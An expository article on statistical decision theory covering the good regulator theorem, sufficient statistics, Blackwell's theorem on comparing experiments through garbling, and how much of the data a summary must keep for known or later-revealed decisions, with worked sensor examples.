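# Sufficient Statistics for Decisions, Blackwell's Ordering of Experiments, and the Trade-off Between Value and Information

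## Decisions, experiments and what it means to keep enough information

Anyone who has to act on a system, whether a machine or a patient, usually observes more than they can remember or pass on. Statistical decision theory studies what they must keep to act as well as if they had kept everything, and what they lose by keeping less. Ronald Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistical methods as the reduction of data, in which a few quantities replace a mass of figures too large for the mind to take in and ideally keep all the relevant information. Economists and control engineers later asked the same question about choosing between sources of information and about controllers that act repeatedly.

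Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and organisms, has a well-known answer in the title of a paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting, the system's state varies at random, a regulator responds to it, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as little scattered as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, meaning that each state has one fixed response. If an optimal regulator sometimes met the same state with two responses that led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the response with the more common outcome would reduce the scatter, so the regulator could not have been optimal. If the two responses led to the same outcome, choosing between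 them at random would be a needless complication, which the simplest regulator avoids. The theorem's definition of a model requires only a function from states to responses, which is less than the word ordinarily means. As John Wentworth points out in the essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a regulator that merely copies the state to its output (the identity map) counts as a model, and the proof also assumes that the regulator has the exact state as its input, so the problem of inferring the state from partial data never arises. A regulator with the same response to every state would also count, if that response happened to be best. The theorem does not cover every good regulator, since an optimal one may randomise needlessly. Conant and Ashby conceded this, and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, count it as a reason why the paper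 falls short of its title.

### Decision problems and experiments

A more careful treatment has to allow for imperfect observation and quantify what is at stake. In decision theory, the state is the unknown fact about the world on which the result of a choice depends. An action is an option open to the decision-maker, and the payoff u(a, s) measures how good action a is when the state is s. A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a payoff for every pair of action and state. The decision-maker also has a prior, a probability P(s) for each state before any observation.

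*The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) counts the prior as part of the decision problem, but also describes a case where it helps to separate the prior from the source of information. A measuring device has the same pattern of errors wherever people use it, but the likely values of what it measures change from one use to the next.

In this literature, an experiment is any source of information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used the word for a sampling procedure, but it now also covers sources such as a thermometer or a consultant's report. Formally, an experiment is a table with a row for each state and a column for each signal. Each entry is the probability of that signal in that state, so no entry is negative and every row adds up to one. Economists call the same table an information structure, and engineers call it a channel.

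Take a machine that is fine or faulty with equal probability, and an operator who has to guess which. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. A sensor on the machine gives one of two signals, with these probabilities:

| State | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Faulty | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Bayes' rule turns the prior and the table into a posterior, the probabilities of the states after the operator has seen the signal x:

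P(s | x) = P(s) P(x | s) / P(x)

Signal 1 comes from a fine machine with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and from a faulty one with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Its total probability is 0.55, so after seeing it the operator should give the machine a 0.40/0.55 chance of being fine, about 0.73. Signal 2 has total probability 0.45 and leaves a 0.10/0.45 chance that the machine is fine, about 0.22. Weighted by how often each signal occurs, the two posteriors average to the prior, since 0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.22 is 0.5, up to rounding. This holds for every experiment. Conversely, as *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) notes, any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some experiment. One can therefore describe an experiment either by its table or by the distribution of posteriors it produces.

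The value of an experiment is the highest expected payoff that the decision-maker can reach by acting on its signal. For each signal one finds the best action, and then one adds up over the signals:

V = Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(x | s) u(a, s)

Here the operator should guess "fine" after signal 1 and "faulty" after signal 2 to maximize the expected payoff. The guess is right with probability 0.40 + 0.35, so the value is 0.75. Without the sensor, either guess is right half the time, so the value is 0.5. An operator who knew the state would always get a payoff of 1. Decision loss, which many writers call regret, is the expected shortfall from the full-information payoff, and the sensor reduces it from 0.5 to 0.25.

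These numbers depend on both the sensor and the decision problem. If nine machines in ten are fine, the probability that a machine is fine and gives signal 2 is 0.18, and the probability that it is faulty and gives signal 2 is 0.07. "Fine" is then the better guess whatever the sensor shows, and the value is 0.9 with or without it. If the payoff for catching a fault rises to 5, the operator should act on signal 2 again, and the sensor raises the value from 0.9 to 0.72 + 0.35 = 1.07. Because the same sensor can be worthless in one problem and useful in another, the ranking of two experiments usually depends on what they are for. The exception is when one experiment is a garbling of the other, meaning that its signal is the other's signal after random processing that ignores the state. This is the condition at the centre of Blackwell's theorem.

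### Sufficient statistics

The operator above had a single reading. More often, a decision maker has a long record and must choose what to compute from it before discarding it. A statistic is anything computed from the data, and a summary is a statistic kept in place of the data. Fisher called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown quantity. Mathematically, once the value of a sufficient statistic T is fixed, every other statistic has the same distribution in every state. The modern definition applies this condition to the full record, whose distribution given T must not depend on the state.

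Fisher arrived at the idea of sufficiency by comparing two standard ways to estimate the spread of a normal (bell-shaped) population. One uses the average size of the deviations from the mean, and the other uses the average of their squares. Both give the right answer when applied to the whole population, but the first needs about 14 per cent more observations to be as accurate as the second. Fisher had shown that the second uses all the information in the sample about the spread.

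Coin tossing is the simplest case. Let p be the coin's unknown chance of heads. A sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, whatever the order of heads and tails, so all sequences with k heads are equally likely. If ten tosses give seven heads, each of the 120 possible sequences has probability 1/120, whether the coin is fair or badly loaded. Once the number of heads is known, learning which sequence occurred cannot help anyone judge the coin, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic.

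Fisher saw that the definition is awkward to use because it requires comparing a statistic with infinitely many others. He suggested that maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, would lead to the sufficient statistic automatically, but admitted that he had no rigorous proof. He was only partly right. According to Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Sufficient Statistics*, under fairly general conditions one can compute the maximum-likelihood estimate from any sufficient statistic, but the estimate is not always sufficient itself.

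What works in practice is a factorization test that goes back to Fisher and to Jerzy Neyman's paper of 1935, and that Halmos and Savage (1949), in *Application of the Radon-Nikodym Theorem to the Theory of Sufficient Statistics*, put on a general footing. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data x in state s splits into two factors,

P(x | s) = g(T(x), s) · h(x),

where the second factor does not involve the state. For discrete data the reason is easy to see. Among records that share a value of T, the factor g is the same, so it cancels when one works out their relative probabilities, and only h is left. In the coin example g is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and h is simply 1.

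Dudley (2013), in *Sufficiency*, applies the test to several other families. For measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares are together sufficient. If only the mean is unknown, the sum alone is sufficient. For numbers drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and an unknown upper limit, the largest observation is sufficient.

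A sufficient statistic can contain unnecessary detail. The complete record of tosses is sufficient, and so is the pair of head counts from the first and second halves. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so any further compression loses information about the state. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, gives a construction for discrete data. Two records belong to the same group if the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every state, and the group's label is a minimal sufficient statistic. For two sequences of tosses with k and k′ heads, the ratio is p/(1 − p) raised to the power k − k′, which stays constant as p varies only if k = k′. The number of heads is therefore minimal sufficient. For ten tosses, it takes one of 11 values, compared with 1,024 possible sequences.

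Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the model of how the data arise. If the coin wears as it is tossed, or if each toss depends on the one before, the order of the tosses carries information and the count is no longer sufficient. A set of Duke University lecture notes, also titled *Sufficiency*, compares two models. For normal data with a known spread, the average is sufficient for the centre. For data from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with much heavier tails, no summary shorter than the complete sorted list of observations is sufficient. Fisher had used the same curve to point out that the average of a hundred such observations is no better a guide to the centre than any one of them. Someone who may later want to check the model therefore has to keep more than the statistics that are sufficient under it.

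### The posterior as a summary

The posterior is computed from the data, so it too is a summary. It is also sufficient, provided the prior gives every state some probability. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

P(x | s) = P(x) · P(s | x) / P(s).

The factor P(x) does not involve the state, and the rest depends on the data only through the posterior, so the posterior is sufficient by the factorization test. It is also minimal, because two records lead to the same posterior exactly when the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every state, which is the condition that defines Evans's groups. Conversely, Dudley shows that any sufficient statistic leads to the same posterior as the full data, because h(x) cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

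If the sensor takes two readings of the same machine, independent given the machine's state, there are four possible records. The chance that the machine is fine is about 0.88 after two 1s, 0.43 after a 1 and a 2 in either order, and 0.08 after two 2s. The four records give only three posteriors because the order of the readings doesn't affect the posterior.

Given the data x, the expected payoff of action a is Σₛ P(s | x) u(a, s), which depends on the data only through the posterior P(s | x). Someone who keeps only the posterior can therefore do as well as someone who keeps all the data, in every decision problem about the state s. Someone who knows in advance which decision they will face can often keep less. For example, the operator with two readings should guess "fine" after two 1s and "faulty" otherwise, so the operator only needs to record whether both readings were 1. Wentworth's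 repaired version of the regulator theorem depends on when nothing less than the full posterior is enough.

Fisher would not have put it this way, because he rejected priors as arbitrary. He pointed out that assuming all values of p are equally likely is different from assuming all values of an angle θ are equally likely, where sin θ = 2p − 1, and that the two assumptions lead to different posteriors from the same tosses. This is a serious objection to reading much into any one posterior, but a weaker objection to using the posterior as a summary. Two people with different priors will disagree about the coin after seven heads in ten tosses, but both need only the number of heads from the data.

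### Entropy and mutual information

Sufficiency is all or nothing. To measure how much information a summary keeps, information theorists use entropy, the quantity that Conant and Ashby took as their measure of scatter. The entropy of a variable with probabilities pᵢ is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in bits. It is zero when one value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. A machine that is fine or faulty with equal probability has an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

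Mutual information is the average reduction in the entropy of one variable from seeing another. The operator's uncertainty about the machine is 0.85 bits after signal 1 and 0.76 bits after signal 2. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the signals, is 0.81 bits, so the mutual information between sensor and machine is about 0.19 bits. The sensor removes about a fifth of the uncertainty, as measured by entropy, and half of the decision loss.

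A summary of the data cannot have more mutual information with the state than the data itself. If there are finitely many states and possible records, and the prior gives every state positive probability, the two amounts are equal exactly when the summary is sufficient. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads, p, is one of a few known values. The number of heads in ten tosses has the same mutual information with p as the full sequence, while the number of heads in the first five tosses has less.

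## Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem gives the exact condition under which one experiment is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem.

Let P and Q be two experiments on the same finite set of states, each with finitely many signals. Write P(x | s) for the probability that P gives signal x in state s, and Q(y | s) likewise. A garbling rule M states, for each signal x of P, the probability M(y | x) of reporting each signal y of Q. Its table has the same form as an experiment's, with a row for each x. Mathematicians call such a table a stochastic matrix or Markov matrix. Someone who observes P and reports according to M gives the report y in state s with probability

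Σₓ P(x | s) M(y | x),

which is the matrix product PM. The theorem is that the following four conditions are equivalent:

- Q is a garbling of P, meaning that Q = PM for some garbling rule M.
- P has at least the value of Q in every decision problem.
- For every set of actions and payoffs, any list of expected payoffs, one for each state, that someone can reach with Q is also within reach with P.
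- The posteriors under P are a mean-preserving spread of those under Q, meaning that one gets from Q's posteriors to P's by splitting each into several with the same average. Equivalently, every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under P as under Q.

When these conditions hold, P ranks above Q in the Blackwell order. The condition on values covers infinitely many decision problems, but a single table M is enough to show that Q is a garbling of P.

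Suppose that a loose contact in the operator's sensor turns signal 1 into signal 2 half the time and leaves signal 2 alone. M then has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the damaged sensor has these probabilities:

| State | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Faulty | 0.15 | 0.85 |

In the operator's guessing problem with equally likely states, following the signal is still best, but the guess is now right with probability 0.2 + 0.425, so the value falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

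### Simulating the worse experiment

A garbling is never worth more than the original, and this is easy to prove. Suppose Q = PM, and take any rule for acting on Q's signals. Someone who has only P can observe its signal x, draw a signal y with probabilities M(y | x), and do what the rule prescribes for y. In every state, each y has the same probability as under Q, so each action does too, and the expected payoff is the same. The best rule for P therefore does at least as well as the best rule for Q. The argument requires M to be the same in every state, because the decision-maker must draw y without knowing the state.

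The same simulation establishes the condition on payoffs in the separate states. An operator who follows the damaged sensor guesses right for 40 per cent of fine machines and 85 per cent of faulty ones. With the intact sensor the figures are 80 and 70 per cent. The damaged sensor does better on faulty machines, but the owner of the intact sensor can match both of its figures by tossing a coin after every signal 1 and guessing "faulty" on tails.

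Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, calls the comparison of such lists "somewhat agnostic" because it considers what a decision-maker could achieve and leaves open what they should choose. The comparison needs no prior, so someone who rejects priors, as Fisher did, can still accept the ranking. Blackwell also showed in 1951 that the ranking stays the same if decision-makers judge every rule by its loss in the worst state.

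### From a failed garbling to a decision problem

The converse is harder to prove. If no garbling rule turns P into Q, then Q is worth more than P in some decision problem. Demuynck's *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (2026) and the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) both present a short proof by de Oliveira that constructs such a problem explicitly.

Let the available actions be the names of Q's signals. Any way of acting has a behaviour table, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Someone who observes Q and names its signal has the behaviour table Q. Someone who observes P and chooses actions by the rule M has the behaviour table PM. Let B be the set of tables PM for all rules M. Then Q is a garbling of P exactly when Q belongs to B.

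B is bounded, because its entries are probabilities. It is also closed: if a sequence of tables in B converges, some subsequence of the corresponding rules converges to a rule that produces the limit. And it is convex, because anyone who can follow either of two rules can also toss a coin to decide which to follow. If Q lies outside a set with these properties, a hyperplane separates them (in a plane this is just a straight line). This means that there are numbers u(y, s), one for each entry of the table, such that

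Σ u(y, s) Q(y | s) > Σ u(y, s) (PM)(y | s) for every rule M,

where both sums run over all states s and signals y.

Let u(y, s) be the payoff from action y in state s, and suppose all states are equally likely. Dividing both sides by the number of states makes the left side the expected payoff from using Q's signal as the action, and the right side the expected payoff from using P with the rule M. Even the best rule for P gives a lower expected payoff, so Q has the higher value in this decision problem.

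For example, suppose a strict sensor shows signal 1 for half of all fine machines and never for a faulty one. Its rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). In the guessing problem, its value is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, the same as that of the operator's original sensor.

With two actions, the behaviour table depends only on the probability f of taking action 1 when the machine is fine and the probability g of taking it when the machine is faulty. The pairs (f, g) attainable with the original sensor fill a parallelogram. Its corners are (0, 0) for never taking action 1, (0.8, 0.3) for taking it after signal 1, (0.2, 0.7) for taking it after signal 2, and (1, 1) for always taking it. The damaged sensor corresponds to (0.4, 0.15), which is on the lower edge. The strict sensor corresponds to (0.5, 0), which is outside the parallelogram.

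The expression f − 4g is never above 0 in the parallelogram, but equals 0.5 for the strict sensor. Its coefficients give the payoffs for two actions. Action 1 keeps the machine running, which earns 1 if the machine is fine and loses 4 if it is faulty. Action 2 shuts it down, for a payoff of 0. With the original sensor, the chance of a fault is at least 27 per cent whatever the signal. Running the machine is worthwhile only if this chance is below 20 per cent, so the operator always shuts it down and gets 0. With the strict sensor, the operator can safely run the machine after signal 1, for an expected payoff of 0.25.

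The proof assumes that all states are equally likely only for convenience. For any other prior that gives every state a positive probability, dividing u(y, s) by the probability of s gives the same inequality. The proof also needs no more actions than Q has signals. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* therefore gives a slightly stronger version, which fixes the prior and the set of actions and lets only the payoffs vary. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) extends the separation argument to general signal spaces, with continuous functions in place of the payoff table.

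Börgers presents an older proof, from a 1954 book by Blackwell and Girshick, that explains why a single garbling can serve for every decision. Suppose that for each decision problem and each rule for acting on Q, some garbling of P does at least as well when all states are equally likely. This garbling might differ from problem to problem. Consider a game in which one player chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each signal of Q in each state, and the other chooses a garbling M of P. The first player tries to maximize the expected loss under PM minus the expected loss under Q, and the second tries to minimize this difference. Such a game has an equilibrium, and the M that the second player chooses in equilibrium does at least as well as Q against all possible losses. If PM gave some signal a higher probability than Q does in some state, the first player could make PM do worse than Q by putting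 a loss on that signal in that state alone. So no entry of PM exceeds the corresponding entry of Q, and since the rows of both tables add up to one, PM = Q.

### Posteriors and convex functions

The damaged sensor shows signal 1 only when the intact sensor would have shown it too, so the chance that the machine is fine after signal 1 is still 0.73. After signal 2 from the damaged sensor, the chance is 0.41. The intact sensor would then have shown signal 1 with probability 0.38 and signal 2 with probability 0.62, and 0.38 × 0.73 + 0.62 × 0.22 is 0.41. Repairing the contact splits the posterior 0.41 into 0.73 and 0.22 and keeps the average the same. Similarly, if Q is any garbling of P, the posterior after a signal from Q is an average of the posteriors under P, weighted by the probability of each P signal given that Q signal.

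A function is convex if its value at an average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Splitting a posterior into several that average to it therefore never lowers the average of a convex function, so every convex function has at least as high an average under P as under Q.

Convex functions matter because they are exactly the functions that show how much a posterior is worth in a decision problem. If p(s) is the posterior probability of state s, the best expected payoff is

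V(p) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

For a fixed action the sum is linear in p, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. In the guessing problem, let p be the chance that the machine is fine. Guessing "fine" is worth p and guessing "faulty" is worth 1 − p, so V falls in a straight line until p = 0.5 and then rises. In the shutdown problem, V is the larger of 5p − 4 and 0, which is flat up to p = 0.8. The value of an experiment is the average of V over the posteriors it produces. If every convex function has at least as high an average under P as under Q, then P is worth at least as much as Q in every decision problem, and by the separation argument Q is a garbling of P.

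Conversely, every continuous convex function is the value function of some decision problem, or the limit of such functions. The graph of a convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. Each tangent defines an action whose payoff in state s is the tangent's height at the point where s is certain. At any posterior, the best action is the one whose tangent touches the graph there, and its expected payoff equals the value of the function.

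For example, the tangent to the function p² at the point q is 2qp − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)² at p = 1, where the machine is certainly fine, and −q² at p = 0, where it is certainly faulty. These are the payoffs of a forecaster who announces a probability q that the machine is fine, loses the squared error, and receives 1 if the machine is fine, whatever the announcement. The forecaster maximizes the expected payoff by announcing the posterior. The average of p² is 0.313 with the intact sensor, 0.270 with the damaged one and 0.25 with no sensor.

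Negative entropy is also convex, so a garbling cannot have more mutual information with the state than the original experiment does. The damage to the sensor lowers the mutual information from 0.19 to 0.06 bits. The statistician Morris DeGroot counted every concave function (the negative of a convex function) as a measure of uncertainty, including entropy. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that P ranks above Q exactly when P reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as Q does by every such measure.

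With two states, it is enough to compare the experiments on the functions max(p − t, 0) for thresholds t between 0 and 1. This is because any convex function of one variable is a mixture of these plus a straight line, and the straight line has the same average under both experiments. Each of these functions is the value function of a yes-or-no decision in which one should act if the chance of a certain state exceeds t. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) gives an equivalent family of inequalities: for every number t, the sum over signals of |P(x | 1) − t P(x | 2)| must be at least as large as the same sum for Q.

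Engineers know the two-state condition from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the highest detection rate a test can reach at each false-alarm rate. P ranks above Q exactly when P's curve is nowhere below Q's (*Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels*, 2020). With more than two states, comparing experiments only in problems with a limited number of actions gives a weaker ranking.

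Only some rankings of experiments can be read both as higher value and as less noise. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows that this is possible exactly when the ranking can be defined by a class of functions that contains the pointwise maximum of any two of its members. The class of convex functions meets this condition. Taking the maximum of two value functions means letting the decision-maker see the signal before choosing which of two problems to face.

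### Testing for a garbling

To test whether Q is a garbling of P, one treats the entries of M as unknowns and looks for values such that

M(y | x) ≥ 0, Σ_y M(y | x) = 1 and Σₓ P(x | s) M(y | x) = Q(y | s).

These conditions are all linear, so finding a garbling rule is a linear programme, which computers routinely solve with thousands of unknowns. If no rule exists, linear programming duality guarantees a set of numbers that proves it, and these numbers form a payoff table of the kind constructed above. The computation can therefore produce either a garbling rule or a decision problem in which Q is worth more.

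Small cases can be solved by hand. Let a and b be the probabilities of reporting signal 1 after the original sensor shows signal 1 and signal 2. For the damaged sensor they must satisfy

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.4 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.15,

which gives a = 0.5 and b = 0. For the strict sensor the right-hand sides are 0.5 and 0, and the only solution is a = 0.7 and b = −0.3. No garbling exists, because b is not a probability.

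In *Blackwell Boundaries*, Liu (2026) proved a geometric version of this test and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Each signal becomes a point whose coordinates are its probabilities in the other states divided by its probability in a chosen reference state. If P has as many signals as there are states, and its points do not all lie in a common hyperplane, they are the corners of a simplex (a line segment for two states, a triangle for three). Q is then a garbling of P exactly when all of Q's points lie in this simplex. With "fine" as the reference, the original sensor's points are 0.375 and 3.5. The damaged sensor's points, 0.375 and 1.42, lie in the segment between them, so it is a garbling of the original. The strict sensor's points are 0 and 2, and it is not a garbling because 0 lies outside the segment.

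The test is fragile because it requires exact equality. QuantEcon searches numerically for a rule that garbles an experiment with the rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) into a version that randomly assigns the middle signal to one of the other two. Such a rule exists by construction, but the search still leaves a mismatch of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the program must accept any mismatch below a chosen tolerance. In the reverse direction, where no rule exists, the smallest mismatch it finds is 0.14.

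A tolerance of this size does not allow for rounding or estimation error in the probabilities. The damaged sensor lies on the edge of the parallelogram, so recording 0.15 as 0.14 is enough to make b negative. In a more striking example, which Blackwell gave in 1951, a two-signal experiment produces signal 1 with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 in three states. In any two-signal garbling of it, the probability of signal 1 in the middle state is the average of the probabilities in the outer states. An experiment with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 is almost pure noise, but it is not a garbling of the first experiment because the average of 0.49 and 0.52 is 0.505, not 0.50.

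There must then be a decision for which the noisy experiment is more useful. Suppose the states are equally likely and the decision-maker can take a bet that pays 1 in either outer state and loses 2 in the middle one. With Blackwell's experiment, the bet has an expected payoff of zero after either signal. With the noisy experiment, betting only after signal 1 has an expected payoff of (0.49 − 1.00 + 0.52)/3, or about 0.003. If the middle probability were 0.505, the noisy experiment would be a garbling of Blackwell's, but it would no longer be one if that probability were rounded to 0.50 or 0.51.

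Small errors don't change the ranking when P has enough signals and Q lies well inside the set of P's garblings. Otherwise, Le Cam's deficiency is often more useful because it measures how closely a garbling of P can approximate Q.

### Summaries that lose nothing

A summary T is a deterministic garbling of the data, since each record x has a single value T(x). It is therefore never worth more than the data, and it is worth just as much in every decision problem exactly when it is sufficient.

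If T is sufficient, the distribution of the data given T does not depend on the state, so someone who kept only T can draw a simulated record from it. For instance, after seven heads in ten tosses, they would pick one of the 120 possible sequences at random. In every state, the simulated record has the same distribution as the real one, so the data are also a garbling of T. T is therefore worth at least as much as the data, because a decision maker can use the simulated record just as they would use the real one.

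Suppose that T is not sufficient and that the prior gives every state a positive probability. Some records with the same value of T must lead to different posteriors. Otherwise one could compute the posterior from T, and T would be sufficient because the posterior is sufficient. The posterior given T is an average of these different posteriors, so a strictly convex function of the posterior, such as the sum of the squared probabilities, has a strictly higher average under the full data than under T alone. A forecaster who announces probabilities for the states and is penalized for squared error therefore loses value by keeping only T.

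*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats sufficiency as a special case of Blackwell's comparison, but notes that a summary and its data come from the same observation, whereas the tables of two separate experiments do not determine how their signals vary together. P can therefore rank above Q even when Q's signal is still informative to someone who has seen P's. Two independent readings of the operator's sensor have the same table, so each is a garbling of the other, yet using both raises the value of the guess from 0.75 to 0.775. The Blackwell order settles which of two experiments to choose when only one is available, not whether the second is worth adding to the first.

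### Origins of the theorem

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced the comparison of experiments by the results attainable in each state. Blackwell credited them in his 1951 paper, citing a private communication. He related this comparison to garbling, which he described as one experiment being sufficient for another. He proved for any number of states that a garbling is never more informative than the original experiment, but proved the converse only for two states.

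Blackwell's two-state proof starts with Q's posteriors and spreads them out in steps. Each step takes the posteriors in some interval and splits them between the interval's two ends, keeping the average the same. He chose the intervals so that the distribution of posteriors approaches P's. The successive posteriors form a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is always the current one, and a theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that the infinitely many steps combine into a single spread. Blackwell added that, as Sherman had pointed out, a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya already contained some of these results for finitely many points, "somewhat disguised".

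Blackwell left open whether the converse holds for more than two states. Sherman and Stein proved that it does for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers infinitely many outcomes. Some papers, including *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (2018), therefore call the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

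### Why most pairs are unranked

The Blackwell order is partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs of experiments unranked. An experiment that reveals the state ranks above all others, and one whose signals have the same probabilities in every state ranks below all others. Two experiments are unranked if each is worth more than the other in some decision problem. In the shutdown problem, the strict sensor is worth 0.25 and the original sensor is worth 0. But if a repair earns 1 on a faulty machine and costs 2 on a fine one, the original sensor is worth 0.15 and the strict sensor is worth 0. Signal 1 from the strict sensor proves that a machine is fine, but its signal 2 leaves only a 67 per cent chance of a fault, compared with 78 per cent for the original.

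For two states and two signals, Blackwell found that P ranks above Q exactly when both of Q's posteriors lie between P's, endpoints included. The original sensor's posteriors for a fine machine are 0.22 and 0.73, and the strict sensor's are 0.33 and 1. These intervals overlap, but neither contains the other. For two such sensors with lower and upper posteriors drawn independently at random, one interval would contain the other about half the time.

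With three states and two signals, ranked pairs are much rarer. As in Blackwell's example with the noisy experiment, every two-signal garbling of a given experiment must satisfy an exact equation, and an experiment drawn at random satisfies it with probability zero. More signals allow more garblings, but to rank higher, P must still do at least as well in every decision problem. A single number such as the variance of the posterior ranks every pair, and as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* points out, a measure that does so cannot be equivalent to the Blackwell order.

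The order can nevertheless settle practical questions, and Blackwell gave an example from sampling. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population carry a gene and 30 per cent have a disease. Either the two are unrelated, in which case 3 per cent have both, or 6 per cent have both. A researcher can sample from the carriers, the non-carriers, the sick or the healthy, and then check each person for the other characteristic. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, one observation leaves these probabilities that the gene and disease are unrelated:

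| Group sampled | Lower posterior | Higher posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Sick | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Healthy | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Non-carriers | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Sampling carriers ranks first, and sampling non-carriers ranks last. Sampling the sick and sampling the healthy cannot be ranked against each other. Blackwell proved that in problems of this kind, sampling from the rarest of the four groups is best, whatever decision the results will inform.

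If P ranks above Q, then n independent observations of P rank above n independent observations of Q, so a sample of only carriers ranks above any other sample of the same size. Blackwell also asked the converse, whether an experiment that ranks higher when repeated must also rank higher when performed once.

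## What a summary must keep for one decision, for several and for all

Only a sufficient summary is worth as much as the data in every decision problem, but few people face every decision problem.

### One known decision

Suppose a decision-maker has seen the data, knows the payoffs and must act later from memory. They can work out the best action now, write it down and discard the data. With m possible actions, the note needs at most log₂ m bits, rounded up, however complex the system is. A doctor choosing among four treatments needs at most two bits, whether the choice rests on one blood test or a complete genome.

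Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, works out which data a summary may merge. For example, two cases might have chances of 0.55 and 0.95 of belonging to the same class. Someone who only has to name the more likely class gives the same answer for both, so the summary can merge them. A forecaster who has to report the chance itself, and is scored on its accuracy, needs a summary that keeps them separate.

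If several actions tie for best, a summary can merge two records whenever at least one action is optimal after both. It can merge a larger group only if a single action is optimal after every record in the group, even if each pair shares an optimal action. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, and each possible record rules out one box and leaves the other two equally likely. A summary can merge the record that rules out box 1 with the record that rules out box 2, because guessing box 3 is optimal after both. Every other pair also shares an optimal guess, but no guess is optimal after all three records. The summary therefore needs two values, and any of the three pairs can be merged equally well. The smallest summary for a single decision thus need not be unique, whereas all minimal sufficient statistics are relabellings of one another.

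If the action is an estimate or a forecast, there may be infinitely many actions, and counting them gives no bound. What to keep then depends on how the payoff treats errors. Sevetlidis collects the standard cases:

| Loss | What to keep |
|---|---|
| 1 for naming the wrong category | The most probable category |
| Squared error of an estimate | The posterior mean |
| Absolute error of an estimate | The posterior median |
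| Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true category | The whole posterior |

So even a single decision can require the whole posterior, if its actions are fine enough to respond to every change in it.

Knowing the decision can also reduce the amount of data to collect. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, studied linear programmes in which the decision-maker wants to minimize a total cost but does not know the unit costs. Roughly, a set of measurements is enough if it reveals the cost difference between any two solutions that could turn out to be optimal. A firm that can ship by three routes needs to know only two cost differences, not the general level of costs. If it already knows that the third route cannot be the cheapest, one difference is enough.

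### A decision revealed after the data are gone

Now suppose the decision-maker knows a family of possible decision problems but learns which one they face only after discarding the data. A summary can then merge two records only if, in every problem of the family, some action is optimal for both records.

The operator from the earlier sections illustrates this. Let p be the posterior probability that the machine is fine. Running the machine costs t and earns 1 if it is fine, and shutting it down earns 0. The expected payoff from running it is p − t, so the operator should run it if p is above t. The earlier shutdown problem is the case t = 0.8, with all payoffs multiplied by 5.

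If the operator knows t, one bit is enough, since all that matters is whether p is above t. After two readings of the original sensor, these are the best actions for two values of t:

| Readings | Probability | Posterior p | Best action if t = 0.2 | Best action if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1s | 0.365 | 0.88 | Run | Run |
| One of each | 0.370 | 0.43 | Run | Shut down |
| Two 2s | 0.265 | 0.08 | Shut down | Shut down |

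One bit is enough for either value of t, but the two values require different bits. An operator who learns only later whether t is 0.2 or 0.5 therefore has to keep all three rows apart. Suppose the operator expected t = 0.5 and recorded only whether both readings were 1s. If t turns out to be 0.2, the operator needs to distinguish mixed readings from two 2s but no longer can. The posterior for the merged rows is 0.28, so the best choice is to run the machine after both. The operator then does worse by 0.033 per decision on average than with all three rows kept apart, because the machine runs after two 2s when it would be better to shut it down.

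If t can be anywhere between 0 and 1, no two posteriors can share a label. For any p below q, there is a t between them, and with that t the operator should shut the machine down at p and run it at q. The summary must therefore allow the operator to recover p exactly. If the readings are continuous, p may take infinitely many values, and no finite number of bits is enough. However, seven bits are enough to approximate p closely, by recording which of 128 equal intervals contains it. The operator then makes a wrong choice only if t lies in the same interval, and that choice loses less than 1/128.

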